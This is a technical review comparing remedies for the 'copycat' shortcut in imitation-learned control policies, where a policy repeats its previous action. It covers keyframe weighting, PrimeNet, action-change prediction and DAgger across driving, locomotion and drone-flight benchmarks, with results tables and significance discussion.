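$$I(m_t;a_t\mid a_{t-1})=H(r_t\mid a_{t-1})-H(r_t\mid m_t,a_{t-1})\ge H(r_t\mid a_{t-1})-H(r_t\mid m_t)$$

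The inequality holds because knowing $a_{t-1}$ in addition to $m_t$ cannot increase the uncertainty about $r_t$. The term $H(r_t\mid a_{t-1})$ does not depend on the network, so training can raise the lower bound only by making $m_t$ a better predictor of the change.

This differs from weighting. In the red-light recording, $r_t$ is 1 when the car sets off and 0 on every other frame. A memory stream that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 1/600, the same as the copycat's, so the loss penalizes ignoring the road no more than before. But the network can no longer get most of the answer by reconstructing the previous action. Adding a keyframe weight to the memory stream's loss would combine the two effects, but Chuang and colleagues did not test this.

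PrimeNet, the method in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, gives the network an easier shortcut than copying. One module makes a rough estimate of the action from the current image alone. The main network receives this estimate along with the full history and outputs the final action. It could still learn to copy, but Wen and colleagues argue that using the estimate is easier than inferring the previous action from seven images.

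DAgger adds frames that the recording lacks, such as frames where the car has failed to start at a green light, and labels them with the expert's action. In the 2022 CARLA tests it used 150,000 labeled steps, which at ten frames per second is about four hours of driving, or 4% of the original recording. The tests therefore measure the effect of a modest amount of DAgger data.

### Results in dense traffic

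The table shows results from Chuang and colleagues and *Fighting Fire with Fire* on NoCrash-Dense with the speed withheld. Each figure is a count out of 100 episodes, averaged over three trained policies.

| Method | Successes | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame policy | 13.1 ± 1.8 | 76.4 | 11.1 |
| Adversarial removal | 31.2 ± 5.2 | 34.4 | 35.3 |
| Unweighted history policy | 34.1 ± 7.5 | 30.2 | 36.1 |
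| Random dropping | 35.6 ± 3.5 | 45.3 | 20.3 |
| Average of single-frame and history policies | 41.7 ± 3.1 | 43.7 | 15.0 |
| Weighted history policy | 41.9 ± 6.2 | 33.9 | 24.8 |
| DAgger | 42.7 ± 5.7 | 35.0 | 23.0 |
| PrimeNet | 49.3 ± 3.6 | 39.4 | 12.0 |
| Predicting the change of action | 52.0 ± 2.3 | 25.0 | 23.3 |

Weighting did about as well as DAgger without needing an expert during training, but PrimeNet and predicting the change of action both did better. The papers that introduced those two methods share authors and report the same figures for every method they have in common, so their results are not independent. If the shared baseline runs scored low by chance, both papers would overstate the advantage of their new method.

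Predicting the change of action leads weighting by about 2.6 standard errors, and PrimeNet leads it by about 1.8. Neither lead reaches the 2.8 to 4.3 standard errors needed for significance with three runs each. Weighting leads unweighted imitation by only 1.4 standard errors, so these runs alone would not establish that weighting helps. Predicting the change of action also had more successes than weighting in all the other tests by Chuang and colleagues, which used lighter traffic, new weather or a new town.

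PrimeNet's advantage over weighting depends on traffic. In regular traffic, PrimeNet completed 81.1 episodes and weighting completed 74.4. On empty streets, the two methods performed about equally. PrimeNet completed 89.8 episodes there, and weighting's 0.6 collisions and 9.3 timeouts imply about 90 successes.

Averaging the outputs of an unweighted history policy and a single-frame policy worked as well as weighting. When a copycat car has stopped at a green light, the history policy outputs almost no throttle, but the single-frame policy accelerates because the road is clear. Half of its throttle is probably enough to get the car moving. This would explain why timeouts fell from 36.1 to 15.0 while collisions rose from 30.2 to 43.7. Averaging requires running two networks, but it needs no keyframes or search for a weight.

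PrimeNet similarly had far fewer timeouts and more collisions than the unweighted policy. When Wen and colleagues varied its rough estimate by hand, the estimate affected the output strongly as the car started and less once it was moving. Of the methods in the table, only predicting the change of action reduced both timeouts and collisions.

The ranking is less certain for DAgger. In the 2021 experiments, DAgger used 120,000 labeled steps and completed 28.3% of episodes without speed as an input, compared with 36.8% for weighting. The 2022 experiments also combined throttle and brake into a single output, which Wen and colleagues found improved every method except adversarial removal.

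In the 2021 tests where the policies received the speed, weighting reached 43.4%, compared with 33.0% for the unweighted history policy. Adversarial removal (35.7%), DAgger (35.2%) and random dropping (34.0%) were all close to the unweighted policy. The DAgger policy drove faster than the weighted one but had 60 collisions per 100 episodes, compared with 43 for the weighted policy. Neither 2022 paper reports results for its new method when the policy receives the speed, a setting in which a single-frame policy is already hard to beat.

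### Which part of the design helps

Chuang and colleagues tested whether their gain came simply from a larger network. They gave both streams the full history and trained the policy stream normally. Successes fell to 23.7 and timeouts rose to 48.7, so the extra capacity seems to have increased copying.

The same check provides some of the strongest evidence for weighting. With keyframe weights, the two-stream network completed 38.7 episodes, 15 more than the same network without weights. Both versions varied little between runs, and the difference is about 6.5 times its standard error.

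They also changed what the memory stream predicts. Predicting the next action gave 41.3 successes, predicting the previous action gave 47.0, and predicting the change in action gave 52.0. The 47.0 is surprising because features trained to reproduce the previous action should make copying easy. The choice of target may therefore explain only part of the gain. Another part probably comes from giving the current image its own path and using a stop-gradient to keep the policy's loss out of the memory stream. Removing the stop-gradient reduced successes to 45.0.

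PrimeNet depends on a similar separation. When both of its modules received the full history, successful episodes fell from 49.3 to 37.1 and timeouts rose to 28.9. Without its stop-gradient, PrimeNet had 44.4 successful episodes.

The current image alone is not enough, however. PrimeNet completed only 13.8 episodes when neither module received the history. Chuang and colleagues also tried adding the predicted change to the previous action and, separately, training a controller on the memory features alone. Neither version completed any episodes.

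### Replacing the history

Chuang and colleagues also ran their two tests for copying on the policy that predicts the change of action. The first counts how often a policy wrongly stops when copies of the current image replace its past images. The second measures a small network's error in recovering the previous action from the policy's features.

| Policy | Wrong stops | Error in recovering the previous action |
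|---|---|---|
| Unweighted history | 40.9% | 0.0483 |
| Weighted history | 23.0% | 0.0504 |
| Predicting the change of action | 16.2% | 0.0750 |

Weighting removed 44% of the wrong stops, and predicting the change of action removed 60%. The two methods seem to work differently. The weighted policy's features still contain nearly as much information about the previous action as before, whereas the memory features contain noticeably less.

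In the same kind of test in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, PrimeNet stopped wrongly in 27.9% of frames, compared with 66.4% for unweighted imitation, a reduction of 58%. The two papers' unweighted policies have identical driving results, so the difference in their rates of wrong stops (40.9% and 66.4%) probably comes from a different choice of frames. The rates are therefore not comparable across the papers, but the reductions give a rough idea of how the methods compare.

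Chuang and colleagues also measured the share of intersection crossings that the cars made on a green light. It was 30.6% for the unweighted policy, 42.1% for the weighted one and 66.3% for the one that predicts the change of action. There is no sign in these figures that weighting made cars start moving at a red light more often, but the weighted policy still made most of its crossings without a green light.

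### Locomotion from joint readings and images

In the locomotion tasks, the best remedy depends on the policy's inputs. The table shows average rewards from the 2021 experiments and, for the noisy readings, from *Fighting Fire with Fire*. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

| Input | Task | Unweighted | Weighted | Adversarial removal | Random dropping | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
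| Joint readings without velocities | Hopper | 293 | 641 | 1,086 | – | – |
| Joint readings without velocities | HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,023 | 1,250 | – | – |
| Joint readings without velocities | Walker2D | 592 | 1,460 | 1,296 | – | – |
| Joint readings with noisy velocities | Ant | 2,922 | 2,930 | 3,727 | 4,069 | 4,097 |
| Joint readings with noisy velocities | HalfCheetah | 639 | 1,062 | 1,148 | 1,215 | 1,842 |
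| Images | Hopper | 740 | 951 | 735 | 617 | 1,034 |
| Images | HalfCheetah | 615 | 819 | 270 | 96 | 822 |
| Images | Walker2D | 614 | 769 | 534 | 594 | 699 |

With joint readings, adversarial removal beat weighting in four of the five rows. Its lead was largest on Hopper, though its reward there varied by 262 between runs. On HalfCheetah without velocities, it led by 227, several times the standard error of the gap, although Wen and colleagues describe the two methods as on par there.

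The order reverses with images, where weighting helped on all three tasks and adversarial removal did no better than unweighted imitation on any of them. Both research groups attribute the poor results of adversarial removal to the difficulty of adversarial training with large inputs. Weighting avoids this problem because its copycat predictor receives only actions.

Weighting made no difference on Ant with noisy velocities. Averaging the single-frame and history policies gave a reward of 4,659 there, and PrimeNet earned 4,798, both above the single-frame policy's 4,198. Methods that rely on the current readings probably do well in this setting because those readings seem to be nearly sufficient. Chuang and colleagues also tested Ant with images. Weighting raised the reward from 746 to 790, which is within the variation between runs, and predicting the change of action raised it to 860.

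On the image tasks, predicting the change of action scored higher than weighting on HalfCheetah (914) and Walker2D (800) but lower on Hopper (894 against 951). None of these differences is large compared with the spread between runs.

DAgger scored highest in four of the five rows that include it, though only narrowly on Ant and on HalfCheetah with images. Its 1,000 queries added only 5% to the expert's recorded data on Hopper and Walker2D with images, but doubled it on HalfCheetah.

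### A drone that repeats its last command

*Aero-VPA* (November 2026) is the most detailed recent test of these remedies. Yeonseok Lee trained a policy to fly a simulated quadrotor between waypoints in a forest. The policy receives one color and depth image, the direction and distance of the next waypoint, the drone's measured motion, and the last velocity command sent to the flight controller. The expert, which plans its route with an exact map of the trees, supplied about 5.5 million frames.

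The cloned policy had a median error of 0.02 m/s on 5,000 held-out expert frames, but it failed all 60 test missions. It crashed in about half of them and ran out of time in the rest.

Lee found the cause by replacing one input with its value from a different frame, leaving the others unchanged, and measuring how far the policy's command moved. The expert's commands in two such frames typically differ by 1.13 m/s. Swapping the last command moved the policy's output by 0.85 m/s and left it within 0.31 m/s of the expert's command in the other frame. Swapping the image or the waypoint moved it by 0.01 m/s. On expert flights, the policy was repeating its last command, and its output barely depended on the trees or the goal.

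When Lee withheld the last command, the policy copied the measured velocity instead, and it again failed all 60 missions.

DAgger produced the first successes. In each round, the drone flew 201 training missions, and the expert labeled every state and took over when a crash seemed likely. The policy completed 38 of 180 test missions (21.1%) after one round, but 12.8% after a second. Both policies still copied the last command on expert frames.

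In the supervised flights, success rose from 73.6% in the first round to 94.0% in the third, but the expert flew more than a third of the time, so those figures do not measure how well the policy flies alone.

Lee then trained four policies on the data from all three rounds, each with a different remedy for copying.

| Training | Test missions completed |
|---|---|
| One DAgger round, no further remedy | 21.1% |
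| Two DAgger rounds, no further remedy | 12.8% |
| Three rounds, last command withheld | 11.1% |
| Three rounds, last command and velocity withheld | 13.3% |
| Three rounds, both hidden in half of the training frames | 15.6% |
| Three rounds, keyframe sampling | 15.6% |

Withholding both inputs stopped direct copying. The policy responded to the image and the waypoint, but its median error on expert frames rose to 0.31 m/s, and Lee describes the policy as underfitted. Hiding both inputs in half of the frames left the policy dependent on its last command.

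Keyframe sampling follows the idea behind Wen and colleagues' method, but it draws important frames more often instead of multiplying their loss. It also has no trained copycat predictor. The probability of drawing a frame depends on how far the expert's command $a_t$ is from the last command $\bar a_t$, in m/s:

$$p_t\propto\min\left(1+\frac{\lVert a_t-\bar a_t\rVert}{0.1},\;10\right)$$

On the expert's flights, the typical difference is about 0.02 m/s, which gives a weight of only 1.2. Even braking at 5 m/s² changes the command by 0.17 m/s between images 33 milliseconds apart, which gives a weight of 2.7. The weight reaches its maximum of 10 at a difference of 0.9 m/s.

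Larger differences occur in the DAgger frames, where the expert is correcting the policy. The policies' errors on their own flights were about 0.5 m/s. If the last command differed from the expert's by about as much, a typical DAgger frame would have a weight of 6, five times that of a typical expert frame. The formula may therefore have emphasized the DAgger data more than the expert's own changes of course. The other DAgger policies were already trained with that data weighted three times as heavily as the demonstrations.

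The policy trained with keyframe sampling still copied its last command on expert frames, where swapping that command moved the output by 0.88 m/s. This alone does not show that the sampling failed, because copying is nearly always right on those frames, and a policy that copied there but reacted to the trees elsewhere would give the same result. Lee does not report the swap test on the keyframe policy's own flights, but the policy's low success rate suggests that it had not learned to react well enough.

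The study cannot show whether keyframe sampling helped or hurt. Lee trained each policy only once, and the difference between 15.6% and 21.1% is not significant ($p=0.164$). More importantly, Lee did not train a policy on all three rounds with every input and ordinary sampling. The closest comparison is the policy trained on two rounds. The policy trained with keyframe sampling completed slightly more missions than that one, but it also had an extra round of data, and the difference is not significant.

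Missing information may have limited all of these policies. In 3.7% of frames from the expert's own flights, the direction the expert chose was outside the camera's view or had no valid depth reading. The share was 34% when the policy from the first DAgger round was flying. The expert could still choose a safe direction from its map, but the policy had no past images to show what was there.

The largest improvement came from a safety filter that runs during flight. It stores obstacles from the last 15 seconds of depth images and changes commands that would bring the drone too close to them. If the drone stalls, the filter steers it toward the next waypoint, so the drone does not stay still when the policy copies its last command. With the filter, the policy from the first DAgger round completed 52.2% of missions and the keyframe policy completed 50.0%. The filter makes copying less harmful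 but does not prevent it.

### Copying in newer policies

Lee's drone policy uses flow matching, like many current robot-arm policies. Torne and colleagues saw no copying in the related diffusion policies, but the drone result shows that generating actions from noise does not by itself prevent copying. The drone policy probably copied partly because it received its last command directly, as four numbers, and the expert's command hardly changed between frames.

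The right remedy can therefore depend on the policy. Torne and colleagues improved their diffusion policies by training them to predict past actions as well as future ones, which is almost the opposite of adversarial removal. That training could worsen copying in a policy that already copies. *BPP* gives the policy only a few key frames from the history, a form of withholding whose success depends on keeping the frames the task requires.

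A policy that performs poorly with a long history may be copying, or it may be sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, which could also explain results like Park and Levine's. Swapping inputs or replacing the history would help tell the two apart, although an artificial history is also unfamiliar to the policy. Both tests need only recorded frames and a trained policy, so a team could run them before choosing between reweighting and another remedy.
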